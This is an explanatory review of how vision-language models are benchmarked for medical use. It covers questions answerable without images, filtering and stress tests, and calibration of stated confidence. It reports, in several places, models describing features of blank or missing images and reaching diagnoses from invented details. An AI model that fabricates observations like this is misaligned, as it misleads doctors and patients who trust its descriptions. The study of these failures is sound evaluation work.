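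Without access to the X-rays, this model could only learn which answers tend to be correct given how the questions and options are written. It had a large advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and they presumably had not. The result does not show that frontier models exploit the same patterns, since nobody trained them this way for the experiment. But it does mean that outscoring radiologists on ReXVQA is not evidence of a radiologist's skill, because a model can do it without seeing the X-rays. Even without special training, the five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 61% on a sample of ReXVQA questions without the images and 74% with them.

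A model that answers without an image seems to do more than guess. The team told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. It was less accurate on all three benchmarks than when the image was missing and nobody mentioned it. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it did better in 23 categories when it wasn't told, and worse in only 5. The team suggests that when a model operates as if an image were present, it constructs one and uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess.

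The experiment does not establish this explanation, though it may be right. An instruction to guess could also make a model more cautious or lead it to reason less, and the team describes its account of the mechanism as an inference. Either way, researchers who tell a model that it has no image may underestimate how many questions it can answer without one.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models for signs of mirages that occur even when an image is present. They could not observe such mirages directly, so they used a proxy based on each model's answers with and without the image. If the model gave the same answer in very similar words both times, they labeled the answer mirage-like. If it said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labeled the answer it gave with the image not mirage-like. They rephrased each question four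 times, which gave them pairs of near-identical questions about the same image with opposite labels. Then they trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the input.

On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, these classifiers were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for a classifier that used only the words of the answer. The results were usually weaker on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that this is because mirages come in two forms. In one, the model ignores the visual input and answers from the text. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They think the second form is more common on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer.

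If they are right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove textual clues would solve only part of the problem. But the evidence for two mechanisms is indirect, and they present the idea as a hypothesis. Another version of their classifier, which used the change in activations when the image was added, was right up to 98% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the mirage-like label already meant that adding the image had barely changed the answer.

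### Filtering out questions that models can answer blind

If some questions do not need their images, an obvious remedy is to delete them. The mirage team's procedure for this, B-Clean, works as follows:

1. Choose the models to compare, and run each of them on the whole benchmark without images.
2. List the questions that each model answers correctly.
3. Delete every question that appears on at least one list.
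4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

Researchers can also have a text-only model learn from the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, then delete any other questions it can answer. The team skipped this optional step when they compared GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, but the filter still deleted about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark (questions before and after) | Model | Without images | With images, all questions | With images, after B-Clean |
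|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (1,042 → 240) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 → 514) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (1,730 → 428) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
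| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The most striking drop was on MicroVQA, where random guessing would score about 20%. On the questions that survived the filter, all three models scored at about that level or slightly below, even with the images. They stayed well above chance on the other two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, they correctly answered about 70% of the questions that none of them had answered correctly without the images, which is hard to explain unless they were using the images. This is consistent with the team's claim, which is only that current benchmarks often cannot distinguish seeing from very effective guessing. They do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

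Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two of them. On MedXpertQA-MM, the gap between them was so small before and after that the swap means little. The MMMU-Pro result is more informative, because GPT-5.1's 8-point lead disappeared. The original scores would have misled someone choosing between the two for a task that depends on the image.

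The filter's result depends on which models take part, since adding another model can only delete more questions. The filtered scores are therefore useful for comparing those models with each other, but the team warns against treating them as absolute measures or comparing them with other models' scores.

It also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models each pick one of five options at random, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the rule would delete about half of a sound benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would have flagged 70%, and 86% of the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would have flagged 97%. They conclude that these counts are weak evidence about whether the questions need their images. The rule flagged only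 17.5% of the questions without answer options, and luck can explain much less of that figure.

Calling three quarters of a benchmark "compromised" would therefore be too strong, and the team says that a high deletion rate does not necessarily mean a benchmark is bad. A better filter might ask a model each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and delete only the questions the model answers correctly more often than chance.

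### An exam written for people

Professional exams seem less open to these objections, because they were written for people. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 233 questions from the Japanese board examination for radiologists, all with images. OpenAI's o3 did best, answering 168 correctly (72%). Without the images, it still answered 156 correctly (67%).

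The 12-question difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.126), but o3 may still have benefited from the images, since a test with 233 questions could easily miss a real benefit of this size. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 59% to 70% with the images, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). GPT-4.5 improved from 59% to 67% (p = 0.030), but this evidence is weaker because the researchers made eight such comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with the images than without them. In the text-only prompt, the researchers also told the models that they would get no images. If the mirage team is right about guessing, accuracy without images could have been higher had the models not been told this.

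Hirano and colleagues also had two radiologists rate the answers of four models from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. Both gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the best ratings overall, although o3 had answered more questions correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the images more sensibly. That may be so, but such ratings measure how plausible the answers were, not whether they were faithful.

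The exam can still be a good test of radiologists even though a model can pass much of it without seeing the images. Its questions often mention a patient's age and symptoms, as a real request for a scan would, and a good radiologist uses that information. Examiners can also assume that candidates have looked at the images, and that someone with at least five years of radiology training can read a scan. They can't assume either about a language model that has absorbed a great deal of medical text. The same questions and pass mark can therefore be valid for people and invalid for a VLM. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well get more from the images.

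### Benchmarks that need the image

Some recent benchmarks use questions that models cannot answer from the text alone. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked people to write questions that any attentive adult could answer about a photograph or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The answers are free text, so a model cannot work backwards from a list of options. Over three rounds, reviewers rejected questions that were ambiguous or that a person could answer just by looking closely at one part of the picture, leaving 522 of the original 3,466.

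The results cover models from the second half of 2026. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, which would give it a mirage score of only 0.12.

That comparison somewhat overstates how much the benchmark depends on images, because the instructions for the test without images told the model not to guess if it lacked information, while the mirage team's prompts did the opposite. Despite the instruction, GPT-6 Astra answered 67 of the 522 questions correctly in at least one of three attempts. For example, when asked whether a seated musician could touch the conductor, it replied that the conductor was too far away, which happened to be correct. Still, most of its 53.6% score clearly depends on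 the images.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is a harder benchmark. Its 85 items include tasks such as counting faces, and people got 96.1% of them right on average. GPT-5.5 solved 9 with the images at a higher reasoning setting. The researchers tested it without images at its lowest reasoning setting, where it solved 2 items, the same number as it solved with images at that setting. The wording of the questions evidently does not reveal the answers, but the difference between 9 and 2 could come from the extra reasoning as much as from the images.

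Neither benchmark provides much evidence about how a model would perform in medicine. Guo and colleagues deliberately excluded questions that require professional training, and a model that misjudges parking spaces might read X-rays well, or the reverse. But developers of a radiology benchmark could use the same method by rejecting questions that models can answer without seeing the image, requiring free-text answers, and publishing scores with and without images side by side.

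### Benchmarks for trustworthiness

Some benchmarks are meant to measure trustworthiness itself. *CARES* (2024) tests medical VLMs on trustfulness, fairness, safety, privacy and robustness, using about 41,000 questions that cover 16 types of medical image and 27 parts of the body. It found that models often made factual errors, performed unequally across demographic groups, and were vulnerable to attacks. *MultiTrust* (2024) tests general models on nearly the same dimensions, but with "truthfulness" in place of "trustfulness". Its tasks include questions with misleading text, confusing images, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and requests that involve private information. Some tasks add an irrelevant picture to a text-only question to see whether the model behaves worse. According to the survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), MultiTrust tested 21 models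 and found that adding images tended to make them less trustworthy.

Construct validity is even harder to establish here because people disagree about what trustworthiness is. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a related benchmark called MultiTrust-X, defines five aspects of it. Truthfulness concerns errors in the information a model provides, and robustness is the model's consistency and resistance when the input changes. Safety means avoiding harmful consequences such as toxic output, fairness means avoiding outcomes that disadvantage a group of users, and privacy means protecting personal data.

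These properties matter, but they overlap only partly with the five claims behind a verdict of "trustworthy for this use". A doctor who asks about a collapsed lung needs to know first whether the system uses the X-ray. None of the five definitions requires that, and a model that ignores the X-ray can even score well on a test of consistency. LLaVA-Med-7B, which answered yes whatever X-ray it received, would be perfectly consistent if someone blurred the image or added noise. Tests of truthfulness give evidence of accuracy, but only on the benchmark's own questions, and a general benchmark is unlikely to resemble one hospital's emergency patients. The definitions also leave out whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and whether its explanations are faithful.

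Combining the dimensions into one number would make things worse. If model A scores 95 for fairness, safety, privacy and robustness but 50 for truthfulness, and model B scores 80 for everything, then with equal weights A averages 86 and B averages 80, although the doctor would be much better off with B. No choice of weights suits every user. Someone who wants a model to read private letters aloud may care about privacy most, while a radiology department that runs the model on its own secure computers may care about it less. Publishing a separate score for each dimension is more useful because users can set a minimum for the ones that matter to them.

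A bad score on these benchmarks is a much stronger reason to reject a system than a good score is to use it. If a medical VLM does badly on CARES for one demographic group, a hospital that treats such patients has a good reason not to use it, whatever its other scores are. Questions put to the model can't reveal whether outsiders can check the system or whether anyone will notice when it fails, because those depend on what the developer publishes and how the hospital monitors it.

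## Stress tests that change the image or the question

An ordinary benchmark includes each question once, in one form. A stress test changes the image or the question and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. The simplest change is to remove the image, as the mirage team did, but researchers have tried many others.

A robust model gives the same answer when a change shouldn't matter. If a doctor asks "Is there a collapsed lung?" and then "Does this patient have a pneumothorax?", she should get the same answer. The order in which an exam lists its options shouldn't matter either. A model should also be sensitive to changes that do matter, so if she replaces the X-ray of a collapsed lung with one from a healthy patient, "yes" should become "no". Robustness and sensitivity need separate tests because a model can do perfectly on one while failing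 the other. LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answered yes, would pass any test of robustness. A model that answered at random would often change its answer when the X-ray changed, but not because of the change.

Scoring questions in pairs helps distinguish both models from one that uses the image. Suppose every question comes with two X-rays, one showing a collapsed lung and one not, and a model gets a point only if it answers correctly for both. A model that always says yes is right about half the X-rays but scores 0%. The coin-tossing model is also right about half of them and scores 25%. A model that reads each X-ray correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, scores 0.9², or 81%.

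### Missing and blank images

A team at Microsoft Research put medical questions through a series of such tests. It posted a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026. Topol (2026), a cardiologist who took part, announced it with the verdict that the models were "not ready". The questions came from quizzes in two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). These are the preprint's results for four of the models, as percentages of correct answers before and after each change:

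| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA questions: images removed | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| NEJM questions: images removed | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image: images removed | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
| The 175, without images: options reordered | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
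| The 175, with images: options reordered | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 | 61.7 → 64.0 | 46.3 → 46.9 |
| The 175, without images: all wrong options replaced | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| The 175, with images: all wrong options replaced | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 61.7 → 89.1 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
| NEJM questions: image swapped for one that fits another option | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

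Without the images, GPT-5 scored less than 4 points lower on the JAMA questions and 13 points lower on the NEJM questions. The small JAMA drop reflects the questions more than the model. The team had clinicians rate several benchmarks on criteria such as whether the questions could be answered from the text alone, and the clinicians judged that the JAMA questions mostly could.

The result on the 175 questions is harder to dismiss, because the team had hand-picked them as requiring the picture. GPT-5 still answered 66 correctly without it. Guessing among five options would give about 35, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. The wording may contain clues that the team missed, or the models may have seen the quizzes in training.

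GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer without an image, and the team counted a refusal as wrong. The drop in accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a model uses its images. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. The researchers chose 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors that explicitly required an image, then ran four models ten times with the original images and ten times with blank placeholders.

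| Model | Real images | Blank images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Felizzi and colleagues call GPT-4o's drop in score the strongest evidence of real dependence on the image, and suggest preferring such models where strict visual interpretation is needed. But they also say the score fell largely because GPT-4o refused to answer. A refusal shows that it detected the blank image, which is useful, but not that it interprets real images better than the other models. With the real images, it was about as accurate as Gemini and Claude.

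The smaller drops are also uncertain. Gemini's 2.4-point drop is between one and two questions out of 60, and the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 7 to 11 points either side of each score. Running the same 60 questions ten times reduces the noise from the model but not from the choice of questions. The study does show that three of the models could answer about four in five of these questions correctly without seeing any image.

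The written explanations are more worrying than the scores. When GPT-5-mini was given a blank image in place of a heart tracing, it described a slow heartbeat with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and reached the correct diagnosis. Gemini similarly invented details of two brain scans, which led it to mistake an ordinary bright signal for the effect of an injected contrast agent. In both cases, a doctor who read only the text would have had no warning that the details were invented.

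### Reordered options, new wrong answers and new wording

Reordering the options had little effect. Of the 175 questions, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer correctly without images and 8 more with them. The Microsoft team thinks that reordering removed a positional clue and made the images more informative. That could be right, but changes of this size could easily be chance, and the smaller o4-mini showed a different pattern, scoring the same without images and 3 points lower with them. Total accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change, for example if reordering turned 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. A better test would count how many individual answers changed.

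In a much more revealing test, the team replaced between one and four of the wrong options with plausible alternatives and left the correct answer in place. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell with each replacement, from 37.7% with the original options to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and finally 20.0%, which is chance. Simple memorization doesn't easily explain this, since a model that remembered the diagnosis for a case should still recognize it among new alternatives. The original wrong options seem to have helped the model pick out the right one.

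With images, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%, evidently because the new options were easier to rule out by looking at the picture. The gap between 20.0% without images and 90.9% with them is also some of the best evidence in the study that the models do use images. A reader who saw only the results without images would underestimate the models.

In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "unknown". They scored that answer as wrong, although it is arguably the most honest choice for a model without the image. GPT-5's accuracy without images rose to 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 45.7%, so these models did not choose "unknown" in large numbers. They may have treated the change mainly as leaving one fewer diagnosis to consider. o3's accuracy fell slightly, to 34.3%.

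Tests that reword questions are hard to interpret because a model may give different answers even to identical questions. The PSF-Med Leaderboard (2026) measures the flip rate of newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which is how often their answer to a yes-or-no medical question changes when the question is reworded. According to its notes, the newer models faced only the 500 hardest questions, so their flip rates don't represent the whole benchmark. In the tests of reliance on the image, only GPT-5-mini had a repeat run to show how much its answers vary by chance. An earlier file also contained GPT-5-mini's answers under GPT-5.6 Sol's name, according to the same notes. Anyone using a flip rate to choose a model should check which questions and which model produced it, and how often the answer flips when the input is unchanged.

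### Swapped images

In its most demanding test, the Microsoft team replaced the picture with one that supported a different option and left the text alone. A model that followed the image would change its answer and stay accurate. GPT-5 instead fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. Both stayed well above the 20% that guessing would give, so they often did follow the new image. GPT-4o gained 5 points but was still less accurate after the swap than GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so accuracy after the swap is more useful here than the change in accuracy.

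These figures combine two kinds of failure that developers would fix in different ways, so it would help to report them separately. A model that kept its old answer may not have used the image, while one that chose a third option probably responded to the change but misread the new image.

The swapped questions may also just be harder. A journal chooses a picture that illustrates its case well, and the replacement may be less typical. The text still describes the original patient, so it can point away from the correct answer. Doctors would need to answer the same swapped questions before anyone could say how much of the drop is due to the models.

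People find some changes hard to follow. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people answered 84% of questions correctly when a movement in the scene left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. When the movement changed which object was nearer, they scored 54% on questions about this, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. The task differs from diagnosing a swapped picture, but it shows that someone who sticks with an outdated answer may still have looked.

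Being influenced by the text is not a fault in itself, since radiologists use the patient's history too. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries talking through 50,312 chest X-rays while tracing the areas they were examining. Each X-ray had at least two readers. Where a history was available, readers mentioned it 54.9% of the time. For collapsed lung, readings that mentioned the history agreed with the original hospital report 16 percentage points more often than those that didn't. Sharma and colleagues point out that for such conditions the request for the X-ray often names or strongly implies the diagnosis.

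Comparing readers of the same X-ray removed most of the general benefit. Across all conditions, those who mentioned the history did only 1.4 points better than those who didn't. Mentioning it helped on 29.4% of the X-rays and hurt on 26.7%. The hospital report was one radiologist's opinion, so some readings counted as errors may have been correct. Still, a misleading history apparently affects experts too, so a fair stress test should compare a model with them rather than with an ideal reader who is never swayed.

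A model can ignore the picture much more than that. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a model given extra training on text alone. On PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope images of tissue, it scored 56% with the correct images and 65% with images from other questions. The answer key had not changed, so a model that used the images should have done worse with the wrong ones. On VQA-RAD, the radiology set, this model and another trained with images both scored 63%, but the text-trained model kept 81% of its accuracy when the image was blank. Two models could therefore have the same benchmark score but depend on images to quite different degrees.

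*CheXthought* also tested a change that should improve answers. Sharma and colleagues gave models the areas that radiologists had traced, as a hint, without retraining them. This recovered findings the models had missed and significantly reduced invented ones. Some mistakes therefore seem to come from failing to focus on the right part of an image rather than from being unable to interpret it. Training on the radiologists' reasoning also made models more accurate at comparing X-rays over time.

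Another sensitivity test is to reverse the order of two X-rays taken at different times, which should change "improved" to "worsened". The choice of condition matters a great deal. In *CheXthought*, about 85% of the labels for change in an enlarged heart were "stable", so a model that always answered "stable" would seem to perform well. That strategy would be much less successful for collapsed lung, which had 635 labels of improvement, 551 of worsening and 899 of stability.

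### A robustness score that rewards ignoring the image

The Microsoft team combined its first five tests into one robustness score, the average of 1 minus a "fragility" value for each test. For the first test, fragility is the average loss of accuracy when the images disappear, weighted by the number of questions. GPT-5 lost 3.68 points on 1,141 JAMA questions and 13.33 points on 743 NEJM questions, so its fragility is:

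(1,141 × 3.68 + 743 × 13.33) / (100 × 1,884) ≈ 0.075

This gives it a robustness of 0.925 on that test. A model that ignored every image would lose no accuracy and score a perfect 1. The second test penalizes a model for doing too well without images. Each test may be reasonable for its own questions, since a model should be able to answer correctly without a picture it doesn't need. But the first test includes many NEJM questions where the picture does matter, and a model that uses images should lose accuracy on those. The separate results are much easier to interpret than the average.

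The team also reviewed the models' written reasoning by hand. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image. In other cases, an early misreading became more entrenched as the reasoning went on. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD and the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Reading the reasoning can reveal false statements, but testing whether it produced the answer requires editing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

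### What newer models still misread

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all replaced the models in the Microsoft study with ones that are better at many visual tasks, so the study's percentages should not be quoted as the failure rates of current systems. On *FlowBench*, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relations between objects and 85.6% of those involving a distance threshold. People scored 87.2% and 71.3%, although they answered a different subset of the questions.

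The newest models can still be unreliable on easy questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, a note from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The benchmark tests whether a model can answer such questions, and slight variations of them, every time.

Requiring five correct answers in a row is much stricter than requiring one, because small error rates add up. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would get all five right only 0.97⁵, or 86%, of the time. But errors probably cluster on particular questions, which would be better for users because they could learn which kinds of question to avoid.

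Google reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam over the preceding six months, but it also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

Many of the errors in recent tests come from perception. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about things not directly visible, and 5% to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Asking a second model may therefore not catch the first one's mistakes, since both may misread the picture in the same way.

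*TuringSpace* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon as software agents on interactive on-screen puzzles. Misreading the screenshot accounted for 57.1% of their failures, and trouble operating the screen for only 7.4%. The most common mistake was misjudging depth. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and most of that difference came from misreading. Seeing the result of an action often didn't help, because the agents misread that too. An agent that checks its work by taking another screenshot may therefore repeat the original error.

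Progress is also uneven between visual skills. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides perception into 21 abilities, and GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in color perception. A buyer who needs a model to read colored indicator lights should test it on colored lights, whatever its overall rank. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models tested had failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in all three runs.

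### From a fault to an error rate

When a model describes a blank image, it clearly has a fault. To know how many mistakes the fault will cause in a hospital, someone also has to know how often blank images occur there. If the possible conditions are c₁, c₂ and so on, and each case falls under exactly one of them, then:

P(error) = P(c₁) × P(error | c₁) + P(c₂) × P(error | c₂) + …

A stress test estimates how often a model errs under a condition the researchers created, P(error | c), but not how often that condition occurs in practice, P(c). Suppose one image in 1,000 fails to upload, and the model invents a diagnosis in 60% of those cases. That adds 0.06 percentage points to the overall error rate. If 10% of X-rays are slightly tilted, and tilting raises the model's error rate on them by 10 percentage points, that adds one percentage point. Tilting would cause more than 16 times as many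 errors as failed uploads, even though it is less likely to cause an error in any one case.

Some mistakes do more harm than others, so their frequency is not all that matters. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ten models' advice on low back pain, counted serious errors separately. The models got 88.4% of the text questions right but did much worse in a small test with images. On text, the base version of Qwen3 made serious errors 4.91% of the time and its reasoning version 1.64%. A flip rate that treats every changed answer alike would not show this difference.

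Passing a test also needs careful interpretation. If a model makes no mistakes on 60 independent questions, its true error rate on similar questions could still be about 5%. This figure is a 95% upper limit, which a standard rule estimates by dividing 3 by the number of questions. With no mistakes on 300 questions, the limit would be 1%. Neither result would apply to kinds of changes to the image or question that the test didn't include.

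A hospital can act on a failed test before it knows any of these rates. If a model describes images it was never given, the hospital can program its software to block any request without an image.

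## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A hospital can block requests that arrive without an image, but it can't know in advance which questions a model will get wrong. A confidence figure would help if it were high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A doctor who reads "yes, 95%" needs to know how often answers given with 95% confidence are right, and whether wrong answers usually come with lower confidence.

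### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level p, the share of correct answers is also p:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Few answers have exactly the same figure, so researchers sort them into bins, usually ten (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If bin b holds n_b of the n answers:

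ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives a confidence of 95% for 100 of them and gets 70 right, and a confidence of 60% for the other 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.05, so:

ECE = (100/200) × 0.25 + (100/200) × 0.05 = 0.15

The model's confidence thus differs from its accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but here both gaps are overconfidence.

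ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out, and if nearly every answer has confidence above 90%, the other bins contain too few answers to give reliable gaps. Some researchers therefore also report the adaptive calibration error (ACE), which uses bins with equal numbers of answers. Small tests inflate ECE. With 94 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of about 0.10 by chance.

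### Why a low ECE is not enough

Suppose the same model instead gave a confidence of 62.5% for all 200 answers. It got 125 right, which is 62.5%, so its ECE would be zero, but the figure would be useless for deciding which answers to check. It could also mislead people about particular groups of patients. The model in the earlier example was right on 96% of X-rays from a fixed machine and 60% of those from a portable one. If it always gave a confidence of 92.4%, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but that figure would be far too high for the sickest patients.

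Discrimination is how well the confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first version of the example has 125 right answers and 75 wrong ones, which makes 9,375 pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in 70 × 45 = 3,150 pairs, and the two are tied in 70 × 30 + 55 × 45 = 4,575. The AUROC is therefore (3,150 + 4,575/2) / 9,375, or 0.58. If the model always gave 62.5%, every pair would be tied and the AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance.

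A model can also have perfect discrimination and terrible calibration. If half its answers are right, and it gives 99% confidence for the right ones and 98% for the wrong ones, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is 0.485. This model would be much more useful than the one that always gives its average accuracy, because anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the numbers. Some studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalizes both poor discrimination and poor calibration.

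### Where the figure comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to write a percentage with its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. But the percentage may depend more on the wording of the request than on how likely the answer is to be right.

Another method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the most common answer appears. If 17 of 20 answers are "yes", the confidence is 85%. For open questions, software first has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "left ventricle" and "the left ventricular region". This method measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake 20 times gets a confidence of 100%.

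Software can also derive confidence from token probabilities. This takes little compute and works well for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. It is harder for open questions, because the probability of a correct answer is divided among all the ways of wording it. Some commercial services return only text, without the probabilities.

Older models' stated confidence could be nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children and asked whether each showed a fracture, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini gave 90 for 99.4% of the images, although it was right about only 55% of the children. Claude's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.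 GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low ones with "no", as if reporting the probability of a fracture rather than its confidence in the answer.

Haupt and colleagues combined each answer and its confidence into a single score for how likely a fracture was. These scores separated fractured from healthy wrists no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52. A conventional image classifier trained on X-rays from the same collection reached 0.905, and its probabilities were roughly calibrated. The three companies behind the vision-language models have since replaced them.

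### Overconfidence in open models

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from three families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They used 2,012 questions from three sets of medical images and measured confidence by asking each question 20 times. Every model was overconfident. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 points for InternVL3-8B (81.1% against 61.8%), the smallest gap, and by 34 points for Qwen3-VL-8B (94.3% against 60.5%), the largest.

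The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was larger on open questions than on yes-or-no questions (40 points versus 21 for Qwen3-VL-8B). The true gaps on open questions may be somewhat smaller, because the language model that marked the answers was rather strict. In a sample checked by a human expert, it had rejected 19 of the 77 answers the expert considered acceptable, though the sample deliberately included every answer on which three marking models had disagreed.

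Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. Qwen3-VL had a gap of 30 points at both 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. Byun and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from the same family 15 times, and the larger model had a lower ACE in 8 comparisons and a higher ACE in 7.

None of the prompt changes that Byun and colleagues tried helped consistently. They asked the model to reason first, warned it that it would be punished for confident mistakes, asked for its confidence in a separate message, and asked for words such as "highly likely" instead of numbers. They also asked for three guesses with a probability for each, which cut the ECE of verbalized confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.356, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. InternVL3-8B improved from 0.353 to 0.140, but Qwen3-VL-8B got worse, from 0.363 to 0.420. A prompt that works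 for one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

### Correcting the numbers with Platt scaling

If a model's answers are right 70% of the time when it gives 95%, software can simply display 70% instead. Platt scaling is a standard way to make this correction for every confidence level at once. Someone collects cases with known answers, records the model's confidence c and whether it was right, and fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

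corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × c + b))

In the example with 200 answers, the best fit is about a = 1.85 and b = −0.91. The formula turns a stated confidence of 95% into 70% and 60% into 55%, which match the observed accuracy. It would turn a new figure of 80% into 64%. The model doesn't change, and the calculation takes almost no time.

Platt scaling reduced calibration error by far more than any average gain from prompting. For the same three models, it cut the ECE of verbalized confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes-or-no questions. Byun and colleagues always fitted the curve on some of the questions and tested it on others, so these figures aren't just the result of fitting the test data. The remaining error looks larger with equal-sized bins, but the ACE on open questions still fell from 0.418 to 0.100.

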